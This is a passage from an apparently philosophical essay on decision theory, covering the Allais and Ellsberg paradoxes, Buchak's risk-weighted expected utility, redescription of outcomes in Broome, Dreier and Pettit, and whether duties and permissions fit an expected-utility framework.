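0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0) > 0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0).

The left side is the expected utility of a 0.11 chance of 100 million, and the right side is the expected utility of a 0.10 chance of 500 million. She would therefore have to take the safer option in the second choice too, so no assignment of utilities fits both of her actual choices.

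The conflict comes from independence. Let G be a gamble that pays 500 million with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. In each pair, the safer option includes an 11% chance of receiving 100 million, and the riskier option includes an 11% chance of playing G. The remaining 89% is the same for both options, 100 million in the first pair and nothing in the second. Independence therefore requires her to rank the safer and riskier options in both pairs the same way she ranks 100 million and G. Preferring the safer option in one pair and the riskier option in the other breaks the axiom, unless we describe the outcomes so that they include what she might have won, as *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) does.

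### Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak's alternative starts from a different way of calculating ordinary expected utility. We take the utility of the worst outcome. For each better outcome, we then add its improvement on the one below it, multiplied by the chance of doing at least that well. The result is the usual weighted average. Buchak keeps this procedure but first applies a "risk function" r to each chance. If x₁ to xₙ are the outcomes from worst to best, and Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better, the risk-weighted expected utility is

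REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of an improvement counts for a quarter of the improvement's value, so Bob, who values every dollar equally, would value the coin toss for $100 at only $25. Someone who considers only the worst possible outcome has r(p) = 0 for every p below 1. A function such as the square root of p gives extra weight to the best outcomes.

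To apply the formula to Allais's case, let u(0) = 0, u(100) = 1, u(500) = 1.5 and r(p) = p². In the first choice, the risky option gives a 0.99 chance of at least 100 million and a 0.10 chance of an improvement to 500 million, so its value is 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 0.5 = 0.985. In the second choice, the safer option is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 and the riskier one is worth 0.10² × 1.5 = 0.015.

| Option | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
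|---|---|---|
| First choice: 100 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| First choice: the gamble | 1.04 | 0.985 |
| Second choice: 0.11 chance of 100 | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| Second choice: 0.10 chance of 500 | 0.15 | 0.015 |

In both choices, the riskier option has the higher expected utility, by exactly 0.04. Risk-weighted expected utility matches Allais's judgements for any value of u(500) between 1.21 and 2.99. The reason is close to the one he gave. Going from a 99% chance to certainty raises r by 0.0199, while going from 10% to 11% raises it by only 0.0021.

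The risk function can also explain caution about small bets without implying the extreme caution about large bets that Rabin identified. If every dollar is worth the same to a person and r(0.5) = 0.47, she will turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. But she will accept an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1,128 or more.

The theory faces a difficulty because people always face other uncertainties besides the gamble they are considering. Suppose that an unrelated event has an even chance of adding 10 to the utility of whatever she wins, and otherwise subtracts 10. Ordinary expected utility still ranks the options in the same way. With r(p) = p², however, the safe option in Allais's first choice is now worth −4 and the gamble about −3.99, so she takes the riskier option in both choices and Allais's pattern disappears. Choosing the 100 million no longer guarantees her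 a particular level of utility. She therefore has to decide whether to evaluate the gamble alone or together with everything else that might happen to her, and this can determine which option she chooses.

### A coin toss between equal claimants

Fairness, as well as caution, can be a reason to care about a lottery as a whole. In a case associated with the economist Peter Diamond, someone has one indivisible good to give away, such as a single dose of a medicine, and two people, Ann and Ben, have equal claims to it. The giver thinks it equally good for Ann or Ben to get the medicine, but would rather toss a coin than hand it to either of them directly.

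The independence axiom rules out her preference for the coin toss. Let A be the outcome in which Ann gets the medicine and B the outcome in which Ben does. Since she is indifferent between A and B, replacing one with the other in a lottery can't make the lottery better or worse. The coin toss, ½A + ½B, must then be exactly as good as ½B + ½B, which is B. If A and B both have a utility of 1, the toss also has an expected utility of 1.

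Whatever she does, one person gets the medicine and the other goes without, so she isn't trying to avoid a bad result. Buchak's theory doesn't allow her preference for the toss either, because both outcomes have the same utility. The risk function has no improvement to weight, and the toss is again worth 1. In that theory, no gamble can be worth more than its best outcome. Christopher Bottomley and Timothy Williamson defended another alternative to expected utility in 2024, which also excludes her preference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, their theory requires a person who is indifferent between two options to be indifferent between either of them and a lottery that picks one at random. A theory can therefore allow Allais's choices without allowing a preference for fair chances.

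Perhaps she values the toss only because it prevents favouritism and resentment. To test this, we can suppose she has no favourite and nobody will ever find out how she decided. Some people would then no longer value the toss. Others would still think she owed Ben a chance, and a theory that includes the independence axiom can represent their preferences only by treating Ben's missed chance as part of the outcome.

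### Consistent choice over time

The strongest support for Independence comes from sequences of choices. Suppose the person with r(p) = p² faces Allais's first choice in two stages. If a ball numbered 12 to 100 is drawn, she receives 100 million. If the ball is numbered 1 to 11, she is told so and can choose between 100 million and the gamble G.

Before the draw, she prefers the plan of refusing G, which gives her 100 million for certain and is worth 1, to the plan of accepting G, which is worth 0.985. But once she knows that the ball is one of the first eleven, G is worth (10/11)² × 1.5, or about 1.24, while the certain 100 million is still worth 1, so she will take G.

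If she can predict this, she can be led into a bad bargain. Suppose that before the draw someone offers her slightly less than 100 million for certain, a sum with a utility of 0.99. She will accept, because she expects to end up with the gamble worth 0.985 otherwise. But she could have had the full 100 million for certain by entering the draw and refusing G. Someone who maximises expected utility doesn't have this problem, because the 89% chance of 100 million makes no difference to how they compare the two plans, before or after the draw. The economist Peter Hammond argued for expected utility theory by showing that only people who follow it, and revise their beliefs in the standard way, can be sure of carrying out whichever plan they consider best at the start.

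The example depends on her preferring G to a certain 100 million, which not everyone with Allais's preferences does. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, gives an argument that covers all of them. A fair coin decides whether a person faces Allais's first choice or his second. She will take the certain 100 million if it lands heads and the chance of 500 million if it lands tails. Because she strictly prefers these options, she would still take them if they paid very slightly less, say one franc less for every prize, including the prize of nothing. We can compare her overall chances with those she would have had by making the opposite choice each time:

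| Prize | Following her preferences | Making the opposite choices |
|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 5%, less one franc | 5% |
| 100 million | 50%, less one franc | 50% |
| Nothing | 45%, less one franc | 45% |

Her preferences lead her to the same chances of the same prizes, except that every prize is a franc smaller.

Gustafsson assumes that a strict preference survives some small loss of this kind. He also assumes that one gamble is better than another if each of its prizes is better than an equally likely prize of the other, and Buchak accepts an even stronger form of this assumption. Gustafsson further assumes that a rational person never follows a plan when she prefers what another available plan offers, at the start or at any later point, and that rational preferences can't force anyone to break such rules. His argument targets Allais's preferences and others like them. He needs notably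 stronger assumptions to defend a version of independence strong enough to yield expected utility theory.

Edward McClennen and Mark Machina, two critics of independence, deny that a person must choose afresh at each stage. A "resolute" chooser adopts the best plan at the start and sticks to it. In the two-stage draw, she refuses G and keeps her 100 million. In Gustafsson's case, she makes the opposite choices and keeps her franc. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that she would be acting against her own preferences when the time comes, which seems to conflict with what a preference is. If she values keeping to her plans, her ranking of the outcomes should already reflect that.

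A "sophisticated" chooser instead predicts her later choices and plans around them, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected the sirens' song to change his mind. She can violate independence and accept the cost. She takes the slightly smaller sum before the draw because she knows she wouldn't refuse G later and so couldn't carry out the better plan.

She might also pay to remain ignorant. If she had to commit before learning anything about the ball, she would take the certain 100 million, so free information makes her worse off. Buchak defends such payments by distinguishing what is rational for gathering evidence from what is rational for achieving one's aims. The comparison with Ulysses is limited because a song changed his preferences, while she can foresee the conflict even though her utilities and risk function stay the same throughout.

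The coin toss between Ann and Ben is a harder case for defenders of independence. Suppose the coin lands heads, so Ann should get the medicine. The person who tossed it can now give Ann the medicine or toss again. She had the same options before the toss, and she preferred to toss. If only the remaining options matter, she should toss again, and keep tossing forever. Nobody who values fair chances would do this, because Ben has already had his chance. Sticking to the plan here means respecting the result. The past seems less relevant in Allais's case. When a person chooses between 100 million and G, she has already missed the 89% chance of 100 million, but she owes nobody anything because of it. The argument from consistency is therefore more convincing against Allais's choices than against a preference for fair chances.

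### Rationality and taste

Defenders of expected utility theory treat the value of each outcome as a matter of taste. A person can be as cautious as she likes, provided her caution comes from how much she values the outcomes. Once her utilities and probabilities are fixed, defenders think rationality requires her to average the utilities, weighted by probability. They don't regard this as another value judgement, because they think anyone who does otherwise can end up worse off by her own standards, whatever those are.

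Buchak adds a third thing for people to decide for themselves, which is how much a guaranteed minimum matters compared with a chance of something better. Two people may want money equally and agree about the odds, yet reasonably adopt different strategies for getting it. She still holds that rationality requires that r never decrease and that a better chance of a good outcome never make a gamble worse. In her view, expected utility theory isn't neutral about attitudes to risk, because it requires everyone to have r(p) = p. In *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, Mongin and Baccelli (2020) also deny that the theory's conditions are universal requirements of rationality.

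If r is a matter of taste, there has to be a way to find out a person's risk function. *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak 2017) describes a representation theorem that provides one. When a person's preferences satisfy a set of axioms weaker than the standard ones, they determine a single risk function, a single set of probabilities, and a utility function that is unique up to its scale.

She illustrates the disagreement with a choice between a stable job (utility 4) and a risky start-up. The start-up has a 0.2 chance of failing (utility 1), a 0.5 chance of moderate success (utility 4), a 0.29 chance of great success (utility 6) and a 0.01 chance of amazing success (utility 7). Its expected utility is 4.01, but it is worth 3.10 to someone whose risk function is r(p) = p² and 4.88 to someone whose risk function is r(p) = √p.

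A careers adviser who knew a client's utilities and probabilities, and compared the jobs by expected utility, would recommend the start-up by a margin of 0.01. Standard reinforcement learning, which ranks policies by their expected return, would make the same choice. If the client has the risk function r(p) = p² and prefers the stable job, a defender of expected utility will think that her preference is irrational or that she has misreported her utilities. Buchak would say that the adviser should also have asked about her attitude to risk.

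## Whether redescribing outcomes rescues neutrality

Whenever reasonable people seem to break the axioms of expected utility theory, its defenders can reply that the critic has described the outcomes too coarsely. For example, someone may prefer tossing a coin between Ann and Ben to simply choosing one of them. That person can count losing without having had a chance as a worse outcome than losing a fair toss, and the toss can then have the highest expected utility.

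Philosophers call this move redescribing, or reindividuating, the outcomes. It can accommodate a very wide range of values, and critics worry that it can accommodate anything.

### The polite guest

The best-known example comes from Amartya Sen. A guest chooses a slice of cake before someone else does. She takes the medium slice when the plate holds a small, a medium and a large one, but she takes the small slice when the large one isn't there. She would enjoy a bigger slice more, but she thinks it rude to take the biggest on the plate.

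If we describe the outcomes by size alone, she chooses medium over small when the large slice is available and small over medium when it isn't. No utility function over sizes fits both choices, since medium would need both a higher and a lower utility than small. Her choices break the contraction condition, which requires that an option chosen from a menu still be chosen when other options are removed. Anyone who ranks the slices once and always takes the highest-ranked one available satisfies this condition. Baccelli and Mongin call having such a ranking an even more basic requirement than transitivity, because a ranking must exist before it can be transitive.

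The defender adds a second feature to each outcome, which is whether the guest takes the largest slice. Suppose the three slices give her enjoyment worth 1, 2 and 3, and taking the largest costs her 5 in embarrassment:

| Slice | Utility with three on the plate | Utility with two on the plate |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 1 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 − 5 = −3 |
| Large | 3 − 5 = −2 | Not offered |

She now takes the highest-utility slice both times. Taking the medium slice from the first plate and taking it from the second are different outcomes, so the contraction condition no longer applies to her two choices.

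In another of Sen's examples, a person accepts an invitation to tea but would decline if the host offered a choice of tea or cocaine. He learns something about the host from the longer menu, and tea in a house where people take cocaine is not the outcome he wanted. Both redescriptions seem natural, because each adds something the person plainly cares about. Sen concluded that purely formal conditions on choice can't capture everything rationality involves.

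### The dilemma

John Broome pointed out in 1991 that redescribing outcomes could excuse any inconsistency. His example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone climbing. His preferences are circular unless "home, having refused to climb" is a different outcome from "home, having turned down Rome".

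Maurice's explanation makes some sense. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) describes an investor, Herb, whose explanation doesn't. Herb's only objective is a high return, but he prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. He says he hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen but likes it when the alternative is Renault. If "Fiat instead of Renault" and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" count as different outcomes, he can rank the first at the top and the second at the bottom, and his preferences are no longer circular. Anyone with circular preferences can redescribe the outcomes in this way to remove the circularity.

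Redescription also weakens the money pump argument against circular preferences. Someone who starts with A and later pays a dollar to trade C for A seems to end up where she started, with less money. But if she cares about which option she turned down, she now has "A instead of C", which she didn't have at the start and may value at more than a dollar.

We can set out the resulting dilemma as an argument:

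1. Either any difference may count as a difference between outcomes, or only some differences may.
2. If any difference may count, every pattern of choices satisfies the axioms under some description, so the axioms exclude nothing and give no guidance.
3. If only some differences may count, someone must say which, because the axioms apply only once we have a list of outcomes.
4. To say that a difference may not count is to say that it gives nobody a good reason to prefer one outcome to the other, which is a value judgement.
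5. So the theory either gives no guidance or depends on a value judgement.

The second and fourth premises are the most open to dispute.

### Broome's answer

Broome accepts that the theory needs a value judgement. Under his principle of individuation, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other, and he links this to how good the outcomes are. If Maurice is right that refusing to climb would be cowardly, the cowardice makes staying at home worse, so he may treat staying at home after refusing to climb as a separate outcome. If Herb's feelings about Volkswagen make no difference to how good it is to own Fiat shares, he has only three outcomes, and his preferences really are circular.

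The axioms can now rule out some preferences, but only when combined with claims about which preferences are reasonable. Transitivity rules out Herb's preferences only once someone has judged that his feelings give him no reason to distinguish the two Fiat outcomes. Broome used this result against a view that philosophers trace to David Hume, that reason forbids a preference only if it conflicts with the person's other preferences or rests on a false belief. Mamou (2018) reconstructs the argument in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. Followers of Hume can't accept a rule that forbids preferences because of their content. Broome thinks that without such a rule, they must allow any pattern of practical preferences.

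Broome's line is also hard to draw. Filipović imagines a second Maurice, who isn't worried about cowardice but would feel silly watching a documentary about mountains at home after refusing to climb one. If feeling silly is a good enough reason to distinguish the outcomes, it isn't clear why Herb's hatred is not, and Broome would seem to need a list of permitted feelings. If it isn't good enough, the rule requires Maurice to ignore something that matters to him, and he may wonder what he gains by being rational. Even the judgement about cowardice depends partly on local ideas of what is cowardly, so people with the same preferences could be rational in one place and irrational in another.

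Schwarz argues against Broome's principle in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*. Suppose rationality requires indifference between x and y, but a woman prefers x and pays to get it. Under Broome's principle, x and y are the same outcome and must have the same utility, so she has failed to maximise expected utility. Schwarz thinks she has done exactly what she should, given what she wants, and that the desire itself is irrational.

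Broome has a second version that partly avoids this objection. It lets us distinguish as many outcomes as we like, but requires a person to be indifferent between two outcomes unless they differ in a way that justifies a preference. The woman's fault is then her preference for x. But someone still has to judge which preferences are justified, so the dilemma is the same under both versions.

### Rules based on the person's own attitudes

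James Dreier and Philip Pettit look for a rule that doesn't require anyone to judge what people should care about. If they succeed, the fourth premise is false.

Dreier treats two outcomes as different if the person actually prefers one to the other, and he has a test for that preference. Once we redescribe Maurice's options, he prefers "home instead of Rome" to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering. By transitivity, he must also prefer "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because if he could go mountaineering, staying at home would mean refusing to climb. But he can imagine it by asking himself whether he would rather stay at home than go mountaineering if there were nothing cowardly about staying. Dreier thinks Maurice's preferences are consistent if he would, and irrational if he wouldn't or if he had never noticed that they were circular.

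Dreier's test excludes some people without judging their values, but it doesn't exclude Herb, who can sincerely say that he prefers "Fiat instead of Renault" to Volkswagen. Filipović concludes that the test is too weak. A follower of Hume could reply that Herb's preferences are odd but consistent, and that the theory was never supposed to exclude odd people. This reply seems fair, but it means that the test excludes only people who are careless or insincere.

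Mamou objects with the example of Mauricette, whose preferences form the same circle as Maurice's for a different reason. She prefers mountaineering to staying at home and Rome to mountaineering, but going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She fails the test that Maurice passes, because she would not rather stay at home than go mountaineering, yet her preferences seem as reasonable as his.

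Dreier could answer that we should have asked her about Rome, since that is the outcome whose value changes. But we may not know in advance which outcome to ask about, and the number of possible questions grows quickly with the number of options. Ten options give 90 outcomes of the form "this one instead of that one", and 4,005 pairs of outcomes to compare.

Pettit distinguishes outcomes by properties that the person wants or wants to avoid. In Mamou's example, a man would like to go to the cinema but knows that this would disappoint his mother, so his attitude to the evening depends on both the cinema and her disappointment. Pettit concludes that decision theory depends on our everyday understanding of people's motives, which we need to determine when two outcomes are the same. That understanding concerns what people actually want, so relying on it needn't involve a value judgement.

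Baccelli and Mongin doubt that Pettit's rule really differs from Dreier's, because the properties a person cares about are usually her reasons for preferring one outcome to another. They prefer Dreier's rule to the other two but think it is often hard to apply. The guest can easily confirm that she was being polite, but if a person with Allais's preferences says that she would regret ending up with nothing, this doesn't tell us whether she divides the outcomes as the theorist does.

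Pettit's rule doesn't exclude Herb either, since he dislikes the property of being bought instead of Volkswagen. We could ban properties that merely name the alternative, but Filipović points out that Herb could easily find others. Herb might say that Italian shares will do worse than German ones because of the two countries' history in the Second World War.

Filipović thinks the difficulty arises because a person's interests determine both what counts as an outcome and how she ranks it. Whenever an option appears at two places in her ranking, she will have some reason for this, and that reason lets her count the option as two outcomes. A stricter rule for distinguishing outcomes has to override some of her interests, and the justification for doing so must come from outside the axioms. He suggests giving up fine descriptions and accepting that rationality requires transitivity only in some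 domains. Transitivity might then apply to investors who care only about returns but not to polite guests. The axiom would remain demanding and plausible, but its defenders could no longer claim that it applies to everyone, whatever they value.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a framework by Franz Dietrich and Christian List in which a theorist can at least state such restrictions openly. The framework distinguishes properties of an option itself, properties the option has only in a particular context, and properties of the context. Someone who thinks that rational people should not care which other options were available can say so by excluding the second and third kinds.

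### Three redescriptions put to the test

Even a redescription that everyone permits may not explain much. Baccelli and Mongin therefore develop each redescription into a full theory of the feeling or rule behind it. They then check whether the theory implies the person's choices and preserves the axiom she seemed to break.

Baccelli and Mongin analyze the polite guest's choices using a theory by Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura, in which a norm forbids certain options on each menu. We can restate the contraction condition so that it covers only permitted options. Politeness forbids the medium slice when there are only two slices, so the restated condition doesn't apply and the guest can't violate it. Baccelli and Mongin call this a trivial success because her choice is consistent with the condition but doesn't follow from it. Their standard is demanding, since we can predict both choices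 from the guest's appetite and manners together, without using the condition.

Allais's choices are harder to rescue by redescription. The usual redescription distinguishes "nothing, with regret" in the first choice, where the person could have had 100 million francs for certain, from plain "nothing" in the second. Baccelli and Mongin object that this counts only some of her possible regrets. If she takes the safe option and one of balls 2 to 11 comes up, she will also regret missing 500 million.

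Suppose we count every regret and measure it as the difference in utility between what she gets and the most she could have got on the same ball. Let 0, 100 million and 500 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.5. In the first choice, her greatest possible regret is 0.5 with the safe option and 1 with the risky one. The figures are the same in the second choice, because the two choices differ only on balls 12 to 100, where neither option causes any regret. If she wants to minimise her greatest regret, she will therefore take the safer option both times and won't show Allais's pattern.

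A theory of disappointment does better. People feel disappointed when they compare their prize with what the same gamble might have paid if another ball had been drawn. Getting nothing is 139 million below the average prize in the first gamble, but only 50 million below it in the riskier option of the second choice. Baccelli and Mongin say that this reproduces Allais's choices if the chooser compares the worst cases. That seems to be a mistake, because comparing worst cases favours the safer option in the second choice, where getting nothing is only 11 million below the average.

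Averaging, however, does reproduce Allais's choices. Suppose the disappointment reduces value by 0.01 times the square root of the shortfall in millions. In the first choice, the safe option is then worth 1 and the gamble about 0.983. In the second, the safer option is worth about 0.080 and the riskier one about 0.086. But the value of winning nothing on ball 1 now depends on the prizes for the other balls, which the independence axiom was meant to rule out. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that a theory of these feelings can preserve the axiom or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both.

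Daniel Ellsberg published the third case in 1961. An urn holds one red ball and two others, each of which may be black or yellow. A person can bet $100 on red or on black, and she prefers red. Given a choice between betting on "red or yellow" and on "black or yellow", she prefers "black or yellow". She seems to dislike bets whose chances she doesn't know. Red has a one-third chance of winning and "black or yellow" has a two-thirds chance, but the chance of black could be zero, one third or two thirds, and the chance of "red or yellow" could be one third, two thirds or one.

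No set of probabilities fits both preferences. The first implies that she thinks red is more likely than black. The second implies that she thinks black is more likely than red, since yellow wins under both bets in the second pair. She also breaks the "sure-thing principle", which is part of Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory and closely related to independence. Under this principle, a change common to both bets should not affect which one she prefers. The second pair differs from the first only in that yellow pays $100 instead of nothing.

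The redescription that Baccelli and Mongin favour separates her uncertainty about which colours are in the urn from her uncertainty about which ball she will draw. Suppose she thinks that each unknown ball is equally likely to be black or yellow. For each possible urn, we work out the chance of winning, take its square root, and then average over the urns:

| Bet | Two black (probability ¼) | One of each (½) | Two yellow (¼) | Average chance | Average square root |
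|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.577 |
| Black | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.493 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.803 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.816 |

The average chances are equal within each pair, but the square root penalises bets whose chances vary from urn to urn, so the person prefers red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Several economists have developed theories of this form, in which the person follows expected utility theory for each kind of uncertainty separately.

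Baccelli and Mongin consider this the most successful of the three cases, because the theory implies Ellsberg's choices. But the theory changes the description of the uncertainty and leaves the outcomes as sums of money. The combined formula is also no longer an expected utility, so its success doesn't fully vindicate the original theory. In their earlier paper, they rejected a different redescription of Ellsberg's case, by the philosopher Richard Bradley.

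### Utility over everything a person cares about

Schwarz thinks the dispute is largely verbal. Economists want to predict things like the demand for goods, so they define utility over material goods and test whether people maximise expected utility. People also care about manners, fairness and safety, so the predictions sometimes fail. Philosophers, he says, mostly want a general account of how to pursue any goals given any information, so an outcome has to include everything the person cares about. One way to ensure this is to treat each outcome as a complete possible world, which includes everything that would be true if the person chose a given option.

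On this view, Baccelli and Mongin are wrong to treat money as the correct description of Allais's prizes and everything else as a redescription. Avoiding disappointment violates the axiom only if the outcomes are described as sums of money, and someone who hates disappointment is not choosing between sums of money alone. Schwarz rejects any substantive limit on what may count as an outcome. He accepts that any behaviour will then fit the theory, since we can imagine someone whose only goal is to behave that way.

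Schwarz's reply accepts the first half of the second premise, that the axioms exclude no pattern of choices. Whether they also give no guidance depends on where the utilities come from. If we learn what Herb wants independently of his choices, and he wants only a high return, his circular preferences conflict with his goal and we can use the theory to criticise them. We can't do this if his utilities only summarise his choices, because we can then always find a description of the outcomes that fits those choices. The reply therefore works much better for people who think utility measures what a person cares about than for constructivists, who regard it as a record of the person's preferences.

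Very fine descriptions also make it harder to justify averaging. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes preferences over every lottery over the outcomes. If one outcome is "Ann gets the medicine after a fair toss", the theorem requires a lottery that gives this outcome for certain, which is contradictory because a toss that Ann is certain to win isn't fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a similar oddity in Savage's theory, whose options include one that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Someone who relies on the theorem must therefore either ask people to compare impossible options, much as Dreier asks Maurice to do, or find another argument for averaging.

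### Where a built system has to stop

A philosopher can expand the description of an outcome to include whatever turns out to matter, but engineers have to decide what their system records. If a serving robot records only the size of the slice it takes, no utility function over its records will make it behave like the polite guest, because the medium slice has the same utility on both plates.

The engineers can add a feature for taking the largest slice. But the guest might take the largest slice if her host insisted, or leave the medium one for a hungry child, and the robot would need another feature for each of these cases. Twenty yes-or-no features give more than a million possible outcomes, and someone has to decide how good each one is or assume a formula that calculates it. A system that learns its own features is less limited, but it still can't distinguish two situations that look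 identical in the data it receives.

The robot is therefore indifferent between any two situations that match on every recorded feature. Broome would require that indifference only after deciding that no remaining difference could justify a preference. But the engineers may have left out a feature just because it was hard to measure.

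## Whether duties, rights and permissions fit the framework

A serving robot that records only the size of a slice can't be polite. Even if its engineers could record everything about an outcome, including who did what, to whom and when, it would be unclear whether any utility function over those records could express a morality of duties and rights.

Expected utility theory suits consequentialists, who judge an act by how good its outcome is compared with the alternatives. Deontologists disagree with them in two ways, as Lazar explains in *Duty and Doubt*. They accept constraints, which sometimes make it wrong to bring about the best outcome, for example by killing one person and using the organs to save five. They also accept options, which sometimes permit people to do less than the best, for example by keeping the last ticket to a play that someone else would enjoy a little more. A theory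 that could represent neither would exclude many people's values. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, cites a 2009 survey in which under 24% of professional philosophers accepted consequentialism or leaned towards it.

### A duty written as a ranking

To consequentialise a moral theory is to rank outcomes so that the acts the theory permits are the ones that lead to the highest-ranked outcome available. Portmore's method, in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007), is to take whatever the original theory treats as relevant to whether an act is right and let it affect the ranking of outcomes instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people who have done this hoped to keep the structure of consequentialism while avoiding the counterintuitive implications of utilitarianism.

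Suppose Carla believes that she must not kill an innocent person, even to prevent two killings. On Monday she can kill one person. If she refuses, two other people will each kill someone on Tuesday. If every killing is equally bad no matter who commits it, one killing by Carla ranks above two by others, so she would have to kill. We can make the ranking match her belief by counting a killing by Carla as ten times as bad as a killing by anyone else.

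Making the ranking depend on the person isn't enough if Carla would also commit the later killings. Suppose she knows that if she refuses to kill on Monday, she will lose control on Tuesday and kill two people. If her duty still forbids the Monday killing, the ranking has to depend on the time too. On Monday, it gives the extra weight only to a killing she commits that day.

| How Carla counts killings on Monday | She kills one person | She refuses and two others kill | She refuses and kills two people on Tuesday |
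|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Her own count ten times as much | −10 | −2 | −20 |
| Her own on Monday count ten times as much | −10 | −2 | −2 |

Only the ranking in the bottom row puts refusing above killing in both situations. It still contains an exchange rate, because it would require Carla to kill one person to prevent eleven killings. To represent an absolute duty, we would need an infinite penalty, lexical utilities, or a ceiling on how much the other killings can count.

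The ranking also applies only to Carla on Monday. On Tuesday the extra weight shifts to Tuesday's killings, so no single utility function describes her for the whole week. Her neighbour, who has the same moral beliefs, needs yet another ranking. Expected utility theory allows this because its axioms apply to one person's preferences at one time.

Some critics find the resulting claims about value hard to believe. Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* quotes Christopher Woodard's objection that the theory must assign very different values to acts that are morally much alike. Carla presumably doesn't think a killing on Monday is a worse event than the same killing on Tuesday. But utilities can represent how strong a person's reasons are for choosing an outcome, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains. They don't have to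 measure how bad events are, and Carla does have a stronger reason to avoid killing someone now.

### Dilemmas and optional sacrifices

Portmore and James Dreier argue that any plausible theory has a counterpart of this kind. Campbell Brown argued in 2011 that some theories don't. Schroeder explains that the strategy fails if nothing in a theory corresponds to how worthy of choice each outcome is.

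Moral dilemmas are one problem for the framework. Suppose someone has promised the same afternoon to two friends, and her moral theory implies that breaking either promise is wrong, so she can't avoid acting wrongly. No ranking of her options can represent this, because any ranking of a finite list has at least one option at the top, and a rule to choose the best option permits her to take it. The philosopher David Lewis took such dilemmas seriously, as Nolan reports. Dreier and Portmore could reply that a theory with dilemmas isn't plausible, so their claim doesn't cover it. But then whether the framework fits every plausible moral theory depends on a judgement about which theories are plausible.

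Optional self-sacrifice is a more serious problem because most people believe that some sacrifices are optional. Lazar uses an example from Frances Kamm. A person may go golfing instead of saving a drowning child if the rescue would put her at great risk. She may also save the child instead of keeping an appointment. But she may not go golfing instead of keeping the appointment. If "may" means "ranks at least as high", then golf ranks at least as high as the rescue, and the rescue at least as high as the appointment, yet the appointment ranks above golf. No ranking can satisfy all three judgements unless "golf instead of a rescue" and "golf instead of an appointment" count as different outcomes, which raises the dilemma about triviality again.

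Lazar thinks moral reasons have two kinds of strength, the strength to justify an act and the strength to require one. In his view, he may divert a runaway trolley from ten people towards two. If one trolley threatens his son, another threatens ten people, and he can stop only one, he may save his son. But he may not save his son by diverting a trolley towards two people. Saving ten people can therefore justify killing two, but it can't require him to let his son die. The duty not to kill two people can require him to let his son die.

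He therefore keeps expected utility but drops the instruction to maximise it. His first attempt at a rule permits an act if no other act is better in expectation. It also permits an act if every better alternative either requires an unreasonable additional sacrifice from the agent or is better only because it benefits her.

Suppose a woman outside a burning house can stay there or risk her life to save either one child or two. Saving both is best, but she may stay outside because either rescue is too dangerous to be required of her. She may not go in and save only one, because saving both is better and no more dangerous. A single utility function can't reproduce these judgements. If staying outside and saving one child are both permissible when they are the only options, they must have equal utility. Adding the option of saving two would then have to exclude both or neither.

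Lazar's rule needs more information than an ordinary utility function provides, including how much each act burdens the agent and how great a burden is unreasonable. Someone who only maximises expected utility doesn't need this information.

In *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions*, Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010) asked whether decision theory is biased towards consequentialism. They found that it can accommodate plausible versions of rival theories, though some variations fit less easily. They concluded that standard decision theory is not exclusively consequentialist, but not necessarily ethically neutral either. Lazar objects that they assume orthodox decision theory without defending it, and that they overlook options, the permissions most people rely on every day to do less than what is morally best. He considers options the hardest part of deontology to represent.

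### Absolute duties and small risks

Carla knew exactly what would happen if she refused, but duties usually apply when people are unsure of the outcome. Absolute duties are then hard even to state. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways to state them.

An absolutist could forbid any act that might break a duty, but then a duty to keep promises would forbid almost everything, since almost any act might break a promise she has forgotten. She could instead apply the duty only when she is certain that an act would break it, but almost nothing is certain, so the duty would hardly ever apply. The remaining option is a threshold, such as a rule against acts with more than a 5% chance of killing an innocent person.

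Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised a problem for thresholds with a case about two skiers. Each skier, on a separate path, is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and the only way to save each group is to shoot the skier who endangers it. The duty permits killing someone who intends to murder others, but never someone who has no idea of the danger. In this case, each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent.

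Each shot is below the 5% threshold. But the chance that at least one of the skiers is innocent is

1 − 0.96² = 0.0784,

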